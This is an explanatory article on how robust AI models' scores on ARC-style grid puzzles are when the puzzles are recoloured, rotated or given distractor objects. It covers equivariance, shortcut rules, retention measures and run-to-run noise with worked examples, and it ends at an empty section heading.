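# Robustness of abstract-reasoning scores to recoloured, rotated and distractor-filled puzzles

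## Grid puzzles and the surface cues a model could use

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of small coloured-grid puzzles that test whether a person or an AI system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced it in 2019 in the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, and several benchmarks (standard test sets for comparing AI systems) now share its format. Researchers and AI companies often cite scores on these benchmarks as evidence of abstract reasoning.

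How well puzzle scores reflect abstract reasoning depends on how a model arrives at its answers. Two puzzles can share a rule but differ in colour, orientation or the number of irrelevant objects. A model that has worked out the rule should solve both, while one that relies on an incidental feature of the first puzzle may fail the second. Researchers therefore change these surface features while keeping the rule, and measure how much of its accuracy a model retains.

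### An ARC task written out

An ARC task consists of a few demonstrations, typically two to five, and at least one test input. Each demonstration is a pair of grids, and one hidden rule turns every input grid into its output grid. The solver must produce the output grid that the same rule gives for each test input. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells and contain at most ten colours, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues explain in *ARC-AGI-2* (2026).

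People see the grids as coloured squares. A language model usually receives them as text, in rows of digits from 0 to 9 that stand for the ten colours. This way of giving a grid to a model is the encoding. The following made-up task has two demonstrations on grids of four rows and five columns, with 0 as the empty background:

```
Demonstration 1
input         output
0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0
0 6 6 0 0     0 6 6 0 0
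0 6 6 0 2     0 6 6 0 0
0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0

Demonstration 2
input         output
0 0 0 3 3     0 0 0 0 0
8 0 8 0 0     8 0 8 0 0
8 8 8 0 0     8 8 8 0 0
0 0 8 8 0     0 0 8 8 0

Test input    correct output
0 0 9 9 0     0 0 9 9 0
0 0 9 0 0     0 0 9 0 0
4 0 9 0 0     0 0 9 0 0
0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0
```

The rule is to keep the larger object and erase the smaller one, where an object is a connected group of cells in one colour. In demonstration 1 the block of four 6s stays and the single 2 disappears. In demonstration 2 the seven 8s stay and the two 3s disappear. The solver sees neither the rule in words nor the grid at the bottom right.

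ARC benchmarks score answers by exact match, so an output counts as correct only if its size and every cell are right. A solver that left the 4 in place would have 19 of 20 cells correct and score nothing. Lucky guesses therefore hardly matter, since ten colours on 20 cells allow 10<sup>20</sup> different grids. However, exact match does not show how a solver reached a correct grid.

The number of permitted attempts varies. The rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* require two outputs for every test input and give credit if either one matches. Some research papers count a single attempt, and others allow three. Tasks can also have more than one test input. The 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2 contain 172 test inputs, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), and a solver that correctly answers one of a task's two test inputs gets half the credit for that task.

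### The ARC-AGI series and ConceptARC

Chollet's original corpus is now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the series and runs a yearly competition, released ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 with harder tasks in the same format. The set sizes below come from the foundation's *ARC-AGI-1* and *ARC-AGI-2* pages.

| Set | Tasks in ARC-AGI-1 | Tasks in ARC-AGI-2 | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | 1,000 | Public |
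| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Public |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | 120 | Unpublished, but some outside companies may have received the tasks when ARC Prize tested their models |
| Private evaluation | 100 | 120 | Unpublished, for the final ranking of the competition |

The distinction matters because a model may have been trained on public tasks. *PotARCin* (2026), for example, cites reports that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were trained on ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. ARC Prize selected the three ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets to be equally hard for people. It expects a system's scores on them to differ by less than one percentage point unless the system has overfitted, meaning it has adapted to particular tasks at the expense of new ones.

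ARC-AGI-1 had already shown that a solver can get tasks right in ways the benchmark's designers did not intend. In the first competition, in 2020, the best single entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but all the entries together solved 49%. Chollet and colleagues report that the successful entries mostly relied on brute-force program search, in which a computer tries many candidate programs until one reproduces the demonstrations. They concluded that nearly half of the private set might be solvable this way. For ARC-AGI-2, they tried to exclude such tasks and wrote new ones in which several rules interact, each step depends on the result of the last, or the context determines how a rule applies.

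They also compared the candidate tasks with one another and treated two as redundant if a single program would probably solve both. This makes memorised solutions less useful, but it also makes it harder to tell what a solver has learned, because each rule appears in only one task. Most tasks also have only one test input (68% of those that the foundation tried out on people). If a solver gets that one grid right for the wrong reason, there is no second task with the same rule to reveal the error.

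*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) covers 16 simple spatial and semantic concepts, including "inside and outside", "above and below", "count" and "extend to boundary". Each concept has ten tasks with three test inputs each, for a total of 160 tasks and 480 test inputs. The ten tasks differ in their objects, layout and complexity but are deliberately easy for people. A solver that understands the concept should do well across all ten, so uneven results suggest that it understands only part of the concept, or is using something else that happens to work on some of the tasks.

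ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, is interactive and has no demonstration pairs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how an agent enters a turn-based game without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Scores depend heavily on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its internal reasoning between moves. These results concern exploration and memory at least as much as rule-finding, and have little bearing on whether a model can solve a static grid in other colours.

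### Shortcuts

The idea of a shortcut comes from research on image recognition. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. One of its examples is close to a grid puzzle. The researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network correctly classified new pictures with the same arrangement, so the ordinary test could not reveal that it was classifying by position. This became clear when the researchers moved the shapes, which made the pictures out-of-distribution, meaning systematically different from the training data.

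A model can pick up a shortcut during training, over many thousands of puzzles, or from the demonstrations of the single task in front of it. The made-up task above leaves room for one. In both demonstrations the larger object also has the higher digit: 6 against 2, then 8 against 3. "Keep the cells with the highest digit" therefore reproduces both demonstrations, and it gives the correct answer on the test input too, where the digits are 9 and 4. Now swap 4 and 9 throughout the task. This is a colour permutation, a fixed one-to-one exchange of colours. The demonstrations stay as they were, because they contain neither digit. The test input becomes:

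```
0 0 4 4 0
0 0 4 0 0
9 0 4 0 0
0 0 0 0 0
```

The correct answer still keeps the larger object, but the shortcut now erases it and leaves a lone 9. A person looking at coloured squares would be unlikely to think of this shortcut, because the colours have a numerical order only in the encoding. A solver allowed two attempts could submit one grid for each hypothesis and get full credit without having settled on the rule.

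The encoding also introduces a reading direction. Text runs from left to right and top to bottom, so horizontal neighbours are adjacent in the sequence, while a cell and the one below it are a whole row apart. A language model may therefore pick up a pattern along a row more easily than the same pattern down a column. A model could also use the order of the text instead of the intended rule. For example, "keep the colour that comes first" gives the right output for demonstration 1 and the original test input. Demonstration 2 rules it out only because the 3s happen to be in its top row. If that pair were turned upside down, the wrong procedure would fit the whole task.

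Grid size is harder to classify, because it often carries information that a good solver should use. If every output is a single cell, the rule probably picks out a colour. If every output is three times as wide and as high as its input, the rule probably enlarges or repeats something. But a model that has learned in training to associate one grid size with one kind of transformation, or that locates objects by counting a fixed number of characters, could fail when the same scene appears on a larger grid.

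The number of objects is another cue a solver could use. Every input above contains exactly two, so a solver could erase the smaller one and stop. If the test input contains a third, small object, this procedure leaves one object too many, whereas "keep the largest object" still works. An added element that the rule does not depend on is called a distractor. Tasks without distractors do not test whether a solver can tell which objects are relevant.

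A model could use these cues, but experiments are needed to show whether any given model does. ARC Prize observed that the systems it tested around the launch of ARC-AGI-2 tended to "fixate on superficial patterns" on tasks with context-dependent rules. It gave no figures for this, and those systems were much weaker than today's.

### Scores in December 2026

The best models now score close to the ceiling on unchanged puzzles. ARC Prize's *Results* table lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, dated 17 November 2026, at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has 94.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has 93.8%. The ARC-AGI-2 figures refer to the 120 semi-private tasks, as ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) states for that model's 90.4%. In May 2025, no model in the comparison by Chollet and colleagues scored above 3.0% on the same set. ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates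 the leaders, as ten entries since June 2026 have exactly 98.5%. Further down the table, scores on the two benchmarks still differ. Reflection's Beam 1.0, from October 2026, scores 74.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 23.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

The yearly competition is a stricter test in one respect, because entrants' systems run offline on limited hardware and the final ranking uses private tasks that no outside company has seen. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score of 24% among 1,455 teams in 2025. ARC Prize released the 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed that year's target of 85%, with Yi-Chia Chen first at 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score for Chen.

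Unseen tasks make it unlikely that a system has memorised the answers, but they protect less well against shortcuts, since a new task can contain the same kinds of coincidence as an old one. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition system that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard, which ranks entries on the semi-private tasks. Several AI agents independently write and test programs that transform the grids, and another component inspects and revises the results. Testing against the demonstrations catches many errors, but in the task above it would not catch a program that keeps the highest digit, because that program passes both demonstrations.

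Human averages are lower than the leading models' scores. Chollet and colleagues had 407 members of the public attempt candidate tasks for ARC-AGI-2 in person. On the tasks included in the benchmark, people solved 66% of the test pairs they attempted, or 75% when averaged by task. The 100% often reported beside these numbers is the share of tasks that at least two people solved, not an average score, and the foundation had discarded tasks that fewer than two people could solve. For ARC-AGI-1, the essay *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study of 1,729 crowd-workers who averaged 76% on the 400 training tasks and 64% on the 400 public evaluation tasks. On the easier ConceptARC, Moskvichev and colleagues found that people averaged about 91% with three attempts.

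The strongest models thus outscore the average person on puzzles in their original form. But on the task above, a solver that keeps the larger object and one that keeps the highest digit get the same score, and their answers differ only when the colours change. A model that scores 95% might therefore fail the same puzzles in other colours, which makes it unclear what the score shows about its reasoning.

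## When a changed puzzle still has the same rule

A changed puzzle is a fair test only if it still has one correct answer and the old rule still leads to it. A short algebraic proof shows that colour permutations and rotations meet both conditions as long as every grid in the task changes in the same way. The proof doesn't cover added objects, so someone has to check each puzzle that has them.

### What happens to the rule

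Ferré (2023), in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models*, defines a grid as a matrix of colours. A rule r is a function that turns an input grid x into an output grid r(x). Let g be a reversible change, such as a colour permutation or a quarter turn, with inverse g⁻¹. Applying g to every input and output grid of a task T gives the changed task gT. A demonstration that led from x to r(x) now leads from gx to g r(x). The rule for the changed task is therefore g r g⁻¹, which, read from right to left, undoes the change, applies the old rule, and makes the change again.

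Here is the rule "extend each dot to the right edge" on a 3×3 grid, followed by two changed versions:

```
Original
input      output
0 5 0      0 5 5
0 0 0      0 0 0
0 0 0      0 0 0

Colours 5 and 2 swapped
0 2 0      0 2 2
0 0 0      0 0 0
0 0 0      0 0 0

Quarter turn clockwise
0 0 0      0 0 0
0 0 5      0 0 5
0 0 0      0 0 5
```

The colour swap does not change the rule, because the rule does not depend on colour. The quarter turn changes it to "extend each dot to the bottom edge". The formula gives the same result. Turning the last input back puts the dot in the middle of the top row, the old rule extends it to the top right corner, and a clockwise turn moves the line to the lower right. A solver that still extended dots to the right would leave this grid unchanged, since the dot already touches the right edge.

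A changed task has the same rule in a loose sense: its new rule, g r g⁻¹, undoes the change g, applies the old rule r, and then reapplies the change. The rule stays exactly the same only if g r g⁻¹ = r. In that case the rule and the change commute, meaning that applying them in either order gives the same result. "Keep the largest object" commutes with every rotation, and with every colour permutation that leaves the background colour unchanged.

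Researchers choose between the strict and the loose sense according to their purpose. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes a collection of artificial rules in which a rule and its rotated or reflected counterpart count as one. This removed 29,423 of the 89,600 candidate rules as duplicates. The solver in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) instead treats each rotated or recoloured copy of a task as a separate task with its own learned label. It gives no new label to copies that are only shifted or enlarged, on the assumption that these changes don't change the rule.

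### Equivariance

A solver f receives a task and a test input and returns a grid. It is equivariant if

f(gT, gx) = g f(T, x)

for every change g under consideration. In words, changing the puzzle and then solving it gives the same grid as solving the puzzle and then changing the answer. If the solver above answers the original with a line to the right, it must answer the turned version with a line to the bottom.

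If a puzzle has only one correct answer, a solver that gets both versions right satisfies the equation, so any violation means that at least one of the two answers is wrong. But a solver can also satisfy the equation with wrong answers. One that always copies the test input is perfectly equivariant and almost always wrong. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026) proves that, for AI models that read figures, comparing a model's answers before and after an edit fails to reveal a systematic error if and only if the error commutes with the edit. In puzzles with two objects, the procedure "erase the smaller object" commutes with every rotation and every recolouring of the objects, so no number of these changes can show whether a solver would cope with a third object.

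The equation also assumes that a solver always gives the same answer to the same puzzle, but language models usually pick their words partly at random. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, therefore state the condition in probabilities: P(s | p) = P(φ(s) | φ(p)). A candidate answer s to a puzzle p should be as probable as the changed answer φ(s) to the changed puzzle φ(p). This version also covers tasks with several defensible answers, which they note sometimes occur in ARC. A single pair of mismatched answers is then weak evidence that a solver fails the condition, because chance could produce the mismatch. Some solvers meet the condition by design, such as the network in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026), which treats all colours alike.

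### How many variants a task has

Ten colours allow 10! = 3,628,800 permutations, and each can be combined with any of the eight dihedral transformations, giving 8 × 10! = 29,030,400 combinations, including the one that changes nothing. If black stays fixed, 8 × 9! = 2,903,040 remain.

Many of these combinations produce identical puzzles. Exchanging two colours that appear nowhere in a task has no effect, so the total shrinks by a factor of u! if the task leaves u colours unused. The task in the previous section, where a solver had to keep the larger object, uses black and six other colours. The three unused colours reduce its 2,903,040 combinations to 483,840 distinct puzzles. The 3×3 example uses only one colour besides black, so it has 72 distinct puzzles. Symmetry also creates duplicates, for instance when every grid in a task is its own mirror image and the eight orientations coincide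 in pairs.

Researchers use a small sample of each puzzle's possible variants. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) follows a common recipe and expands each puzzle into 1,000 variants for training. For testing, even a very large sample of one puzzle's variants covers a single rule, so it can show precisely how a solver handles that rule but adds no information about how it handles others.

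### Changing the whole task, one demonstration or only the test input

The algebra above requires the same change to every grid. With such a change, the experimenter does not need to know the rule, because the correct answer is the old answer with the same change applied. The experimenter can also reverse the change in the solver's output and compare the result with the old answer. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning*, use this reversal to combine their model's answers to 32 versions of a puzzle.

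Two similar designs have different consequences. If each demonstration is changed in its own way, the demonstrations may no longer share a rule. If only the test input changes, the correct answer is r(gx), the old rule applied to the new input. This equals g r(x), the old answer with the same change applied, only if the rule and the change commute on that input. The table shows what happens to two rules that do not commute with the change.

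| What changes | "Extend each dot to the right edge", with a quarter turn clockwise | "Turn every 5 into a 3", with 3 and 7 swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Every grid of the task | The rule becomes "extend each dot to the bottom edge" | The rule becomes "turn every 5 into a 7" |
| One demonstration | One demonstration extends dots to the right and another extends them downwards, so the direction for the test is unclear | One demonstration turns 5s into 3s and another turns 5s into 7s |
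| Only the test input | Dots must still extend to the right, so turning the old answer gives the wrong grid | 5s must still become 3s, so swapping colours in the old answer gives the wrong grid |

Changing only the test input can therefore lead to a scoring error. If the experimenter applies the same change to the original answer and scores against that, a solver that correctly followed the demonstrations gets no credit. The change can also leave the puzzle without a clear answer. For example, if the 5s in the second task's test input become 2s, the demonstrations do not show whether the 2s should turn into 3s or stay as they are.

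The designs are easy to confuse. For example, the swap of 4 and 9 in the previous section was a whole-task change, even though it altered only the test grids.

Changing a single demonstration does not change the rule if the rule ignores the changed feature. Making dots red in one demonstration and blue in another even helps a solver by showing that their colour is irrelevant. *Infusing Lattice Symmetry Priors in Attention Mechanisms for Sample-Efficient Abstract Geometric Reasoning* (2023) relies on this to create extra training examples, on the stated assumption that recolouring does not affect purely geometric tasks.

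Across ARC as a whole, the assumption that recolouring preserves a puzzle's rule often fails. In *TraceViT*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated new grid pairs for existing tasks and wanted to recolour them while leaving the official examples unchanged. They checked 500 ARC-AGI-2 training tasks by hand to see where this was safe. They ruled out recolouring altogether in 80 tasks, and in another 324 they had to keep at least one colour fixed because it carried part of the rule, as when a legend assigns a shape to each colour. Automatic checks were not enough, because a recoloured pair can be consistent in itself and still contradict the official examples.

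A task can also supply the missing information. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* uses artificial tasks in which every pair has a new set of colours, but each input includes a strip of ten cells that identifies the colour of the background, the objects, the result and three other elements. The rules refer only to these roles.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a program-writing solver whose developers considered adding rotated and mirrored copies of the demonstrations, to give each candidate program more examples to pass. They decided against it because some rules depend on absolute direction. If objects fall to the bottom of the grid, a rotated copy shows them falling sideways. They also rejected recoloured copies, arguing that a program that overfits the original examples will typically pass these too. Recolouring does expose some shortcuts,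 however. In the task from the previous section, swapping 6 and 2 in demonstration 1 exposes a program that keeps the highest digit.

### Why distractors are different

Adding an object to a grid changes its contents rather than relabelling them, so the experimenter has to find the new answer by applying the rule to the new input, not by making the same change to the old answer. The effect of the addition depends on the rule. If the task is to keep the largest object and erase the rest, adding a small object leaves the output unchanged. If the task is to recolour the largest object, the added object must appear in the output too. If the task is to count the objects, an extra object changes the answer and so is not a distractor, unless the demonstrations have shown that objects of its kind do not count.

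The addition can also make a clear task ambiguous. Here is the test input from the previous section with a third object, a pair of 1s at the lower right:

```
0 0 9 9 0
0 0 9 0 0
4 0 9 0 1
0 0 0 0 1
```

The rule "keep the largest object" leaves only the 9s, while "erase the smallest object" removes the 4 and leaves the 9s and the 1s. Both rules fit the demonstrations, which each contain exactly two objects, and neither is obviously more natural, so a solver that leaves the 1s in place has not necessarily used a shortcut. An object as large as the 9s would be even worse, because no single object would be the largest.

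A third object in at least one demonstration would remove the ambiguity, but it would also make the puzzle easier, because the solver could see how to treat extra objects. Random specks are also ambiguous. Some ARC tasks require the solver to clean up a noisy picture, so a solver may reasonably think the specks should be erased. If the experimenter expects them to stay, the demonstrations have to include specks that stay.

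Despite these difficulties, distractors can reveal errors that recolouring and rotation cannot. They are more informative when paired with additions that should change the answer. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) proposes varying ARC tasks in ways that either preserve or modify the relevant structure, and checking whether a solver's behaviour changes accordingly. In the grid above, once the rule is clear, a small extra object should leave the answer unchanged, while a very large one should become the new answer. A solver that ignores everything new would pass the first test but fail the second.

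### Checks on changed puzzles

The most direct safeguard is a program that applies the rule to compute the output for any input. Task generators, such as those in *ARC-GEN* (2025), produce answers together with puzzles. These programs also need checking. Liu and colleagues looked for identical inputs with different outputs, which would mean that no rule fits. They also found that enlarging the grids or adding objects could create cases that a program's author had not planned for. The program might then drop objects without warning and produce a grid that looked normal but was incomplete.

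A correct program does not guarantee that the demonstrations reveal its rule, so a uniqueness check is needed to test whether they rule out competing explanations. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes a strict version for tasks with six pairs, counting the test pair. Up to eight of the most similar rules in the collection, and every rule that differs from the intended one in a single element, had to be wrong on at least two pairs. Twelve simple shortcut programs, including copying the input, swapping two colours and repeating a demonstration's output, also had to fail on the test. Of the 18,635 rules that entered this stage, 13,166 yielded a valid task. The same shortcut programs solved 15.7% of the tasks from an earlier generator by the same researchers, so the problem is not rare. However, such a check covers only the competitors on its list, and the researchers did not test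 whether people could work out the rules.

Human solvers can notice alternative rules that nobody has listed. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) reports that at least one of three people with high IQs solved each original ARC task. *H-ARC* (2024), the study of 1,729 crowd-workers, found that 98.8% of the tasks had at least one solver. Each worker received five of 800 tasks, so about eleven people tried each task. One success among eleven shows that people can find the expected answer, but others may have found a different rule that fits equally well. A more useful test of a changed puzzle is whether most people who find a rule that fits the examples give the same answer. The test needs new participants, because anyone who has solved the original may remember it.

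### The objection from human priors

Equivariance requires a solver to treat all orientations and colours alike, but people may not do so. Chollet designed ARC for solvers with certain basic knowledge, which he calls core knowledge priors and describes as close to innate. His list in *On the Measure of Intelligence* covers objects, goals, numbers, and basic geometry and topology. It mentions neither gravity nor a background colour, but later work includes both. ARC Prize's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists gravity among the priors for its interactive games, and Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, made black the background of their tasks, "following human conventions".

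Black is also unusually common in the data. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, it is the most frequent colour in 66.8% of the input grids in the ARC-AGI-2 training set and in 34.5% of those in the public evaluation set. If all ten colours were equally likely, the figure would be about 10%. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) justify their equivariant network by arguing that a puzzle would be just as likely to appear in any colours or orientation, but people have not designed the tasks this way, at least for black.

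Video-game experiments provide evidence that such changes affect people. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) had 120 people play each of several versions of a game with platforms and ladders. Players finished the original in 1.8 minutes on average and needed close to 3 minutes when the whole game was turned on its side. In a simpler game, new textures that hid what the objects were doubled people's average time from about one minute to two. A learning program without prior knowledge needed about 4 million actions for either version of the simpler game, while people needed only 3,000 to 6,500. The program was thus less sensitive to surface changes than people were, but far less efficient.

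These experiments measured speed in games that people had to explore and control, so they do not show that people would get a rotated ARC task wrong. But they suggest that being unaffected by surface changes is not in itself a sign of human-like reasoning.

How much the objection matters depends on whether the demonstrations determine the rule. Suppose they show blocks dropping onto a grey bar at the bottom of the grid, but the bar in the test input is on the left. The blocks could fall down or move towards the bar, and a person might reasonably choose falling. If the whole task is turned upside down, the demonstrations show blocks rising to a bar at the top, and the same person might decide that blocks move towards the bar. Together, the two answers violate equivariance, but neither is unreasonable. If another demonstration had ruled out falling, expectations about gravity could explain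 why the person answered slowly, but a wrong answer would still be an error.

Equivariance is therefore a reasonable standard for tasks that pass a uniqueness check. Testing whether a model is less robust than people also requires people to attempt the same changed puzzles.

Experimenters can avoid part of the problem by keeping black fixed, as Haim and McNamee did when they permuted only the other nine colours. This protects the usual black background, but Liu and colleagues counted 113 tasks out of 500 with a background of another colour that could safely change. Keeping black fixed also fails to test whether a solver always treats the digit 0 as empty space, because 0 never stands for an object in the changed puzzles.

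## How retention is calculated and how it can mislead

A model that attempts a task in its original and changed forms can solve both, only the original, only the changed form, or neither. Retention condenses these outcomes across all tasks into one percentage, which can be calculated in more than one way. Some of the apparent loss may also be unrelated to the change, because a model can answer the same puzzle differently on different attempts.

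### The measures in a worked example

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model attempts 400 tasks once unchanged and once with permuted colours:

| | Solved when recoloured | Failed when recoloured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved unchanged | 250 | 70 | 320 |
| Failed unchanged | 14 | 66 | 80 |
| Total | 264 | 136 | 400 |

Aggregate retention is the number of tasks solved after the puzzles are altered divided by the number solved before, here 264/320 = 82.5%. Paired retention is the share of the originally solved tasks that the model still solves, here 250/320 = 78.1%. It is lower because it excludes the 14 tasks that the model solved only in altered form. If there had been 70 such tasks, enough to offset the 70 that the model lost, aggregate retention would be 100% and paired retention would still be 78.1%.

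The flip rate is the share of all tasks whose result changed in either direction, which here is (70 + 14)/400 = 21%. It measures instability and does not distinguish losses from gains.

McNemar's test, which is used for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. It uses only the 84 tasks that flipped, of which 70 were losses and 14 were gains. If recolouring had no effect, losses and gains would be equally likely, so there should be about 42 of each. The test statistic is (70 − 14)²/84 ≈ 37, and chance alone would produce a value this large about one time in a billion. The model therefore did worse on the recoloured tasks, although the test does not measure the size of the effect or identify its cause. Accuracy fell by 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 18.

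Calculating that interval requires the result for each task. Treating the two totals as coming from unrelated sets of tasks widens it to about 8 to 20 points. For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating differences question by question. A reader who knows only that accuracy fell from 80% to 66% can calculate aggregate retention, but paired retention could be anywhere from 57.5% to 82.5%.

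With several variants of each task, researchers can also use a strict score, which counts a task only if the model solves every variant. *ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this score for 493 photographs, each with a question whose answer does not depend on colour. A model gets credit for a photograph only if it answers correctly for the original and all nine recoloured versions.

A strict score falls as the number of variants rises. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each variant solves ten out of ten only 60% of the time. In *PotARCin*, GPT-5.4 attempted ten rounds of new exercises on each of 20 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. To pass a round, it had to succeed on five exercises with the same rule, such as writing a program for the rule and repairing a faulty grid pair. Its average pass rate was 70%, but the share of tasks it had passed in every round so far fell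 from 65% after one round to 45% after two and 25% after ten. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of ten test inputs on 93.21% of tasks but all ten on only 23.17%. Strict scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of variants.

### Repeat-run noise

Researchers can find out how much of a loss is due to the change by giving the model the unchanged tasks a second time, as Beger and colleagues did when they tested GPT-5.2 twice with digits and twice with substituted symbols. In the invented example, suppose the model solves 290 of the 320 tasks (90.6%) again when they are repeated unchanged. About 30 of the 70 losses would then have been likely without recolouring. The other 40 are 12.5% of the 320, little more than half of the 21.9% loss that paired retention showed.

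Aggregate retention does not have this bias, because a repeat run also solves some tasks that the model failed the first time. If it gains about 30, offsetting its losses, the total stays at 320. Compared with such a repeat, recolouring caused 40 more losses and 16 fewer gains, which together account for the 56-task fall from 320 to 264. The bias therefore does not affect the 14-point drop in accuracy.

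The bias is worst when researchers change only tasks the model has already solved, because no gains are then possible and every random failure looks like an effect of the change. GPT-5.4 had already passed all 20 tasks in the *PotARCin* experiment, yet it passed only 13 of them in the first new round. The researchers could not separate the effect of the new exercises from the randomness of the model's answers.

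In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) measured how much results varied between repeat runs on 48 ConceptARC test cases, three from one task in each of the 16 concepts. Three models received every case as text in three runs, with one attempt per run. OpenAI's o3 was either right all three times or wrong all three times on 81.3% of the cases, compared with 72.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 52.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models' average accuracies, in the same order, were 74.3%, 68.8% and 61.1%.

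Two other studies report enough detail to calculate the same measures. *PotARCin* compares two runs on 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, with a pass again requiring all five exercises. GPT-5.4 passed 185 tasks in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 in both. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports two single attempts by the open model Qwen3.8-27B at the 172 public test inputs of ARC-AGI-2. The model solved 59 in one attempt and 64 in the other, but only 39 in both. The table shows the resulting paired retention and flip rates. In both studies, the puzzles were the same each time, with nothing recoloured, rotated or added.

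| Model | Unchanged test, run more than once | Source | Paired retention | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48 ConceptARC test cases | Beger and colleagues | 92% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 ConceptARC test cases | Beger and colleagues | 87% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48 ConceptARC test cases | Beger and colleagues | 74% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, five exercises each | *PotARCin* | 79% | 20% |
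| Kimi K2.5 | 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, five exercises each | *PotARCin* | 63% | 26% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 172 ARC-AGI-2 test inputs | *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* | 66% | 26% |

Claude Sonnet 4 thus "lost" an average of a quarter of its solved cases when nothing had changed, more than the model in the invented example lost through recolouring. GPT-5.4's flip rate of 20% is close to the 21% in that example, but its 39 losses and 42 gains almost cancel out, and McNemar's statistic is 0.1. Today's best models probably flip less often on these benchmarks, since a model that solves nearly every task has few borderline tasks. This is a reason to measure the noise separately for each model instead of reusing an older model's figure.

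Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model's varying answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over many runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise. The 95% interval that Beger and colleagues give for o3's accuracy, 70.8% to 77.8%, covers only prediction noise, because they calculated it by resampling the answers to each case. A different choice of 48 cases could easily move the result by another six points. Data noise matters whenever a conclusion is about puzzles in general and not just the ones tested.

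Using many variants of the same tasks does not solve this problem, because 50 tasks in eight orientations still cover only 50 rules. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) addresses a similar problem in tests that use several paraphrases of each question. Paraphrases of one question are not independent, so the paper resamples whole questions when estimating uncertainty. The equivalent for puzzles is to resample each task with all its variants.

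### Small test sets

The public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2 has only 120 tasks, so each is worth 0.83 percentage points. Suppose a model solves 96 of them unchanged, then loses 10 and gains 4 when the colours change. Aggregate retention is 93.8%, but chance alone would produce an imbalance at least this large 18% of the time. The result is weak evidence for either an effect or robustness, because the 95% interval for the change in score runs from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 11. To show that a change makes no important difference, researchers must decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, then show that the interval excludes a loss of that size.

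Real comparisons on this set have the same problem. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.8-27B solved 63 of the 172 public test inputs and the original solved 57. The fine-tuned model solved 29 inputs that the original missed, and missed 23 that the original solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time (p = 0.49). On the 120 semi-private tasks, a smaller solver's scores had a standard deviation of 1.94 points across identical runs. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so a gap of four or five points would not be surprising.

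Running both versions of a task several times makes small effects easier to detect, even when researchers cannot obtain more tasks. For a test with 164 questions and a model that gets half of them right, Wang calculates that a difference must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant in an unpaired analysis. Pairing the results by question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging several answers per question reduces it to between 2 and 4. These figures are for comparisons between two models, but the same reasoning applies to one model on two versions of a task.

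### Floor and ceiling effects

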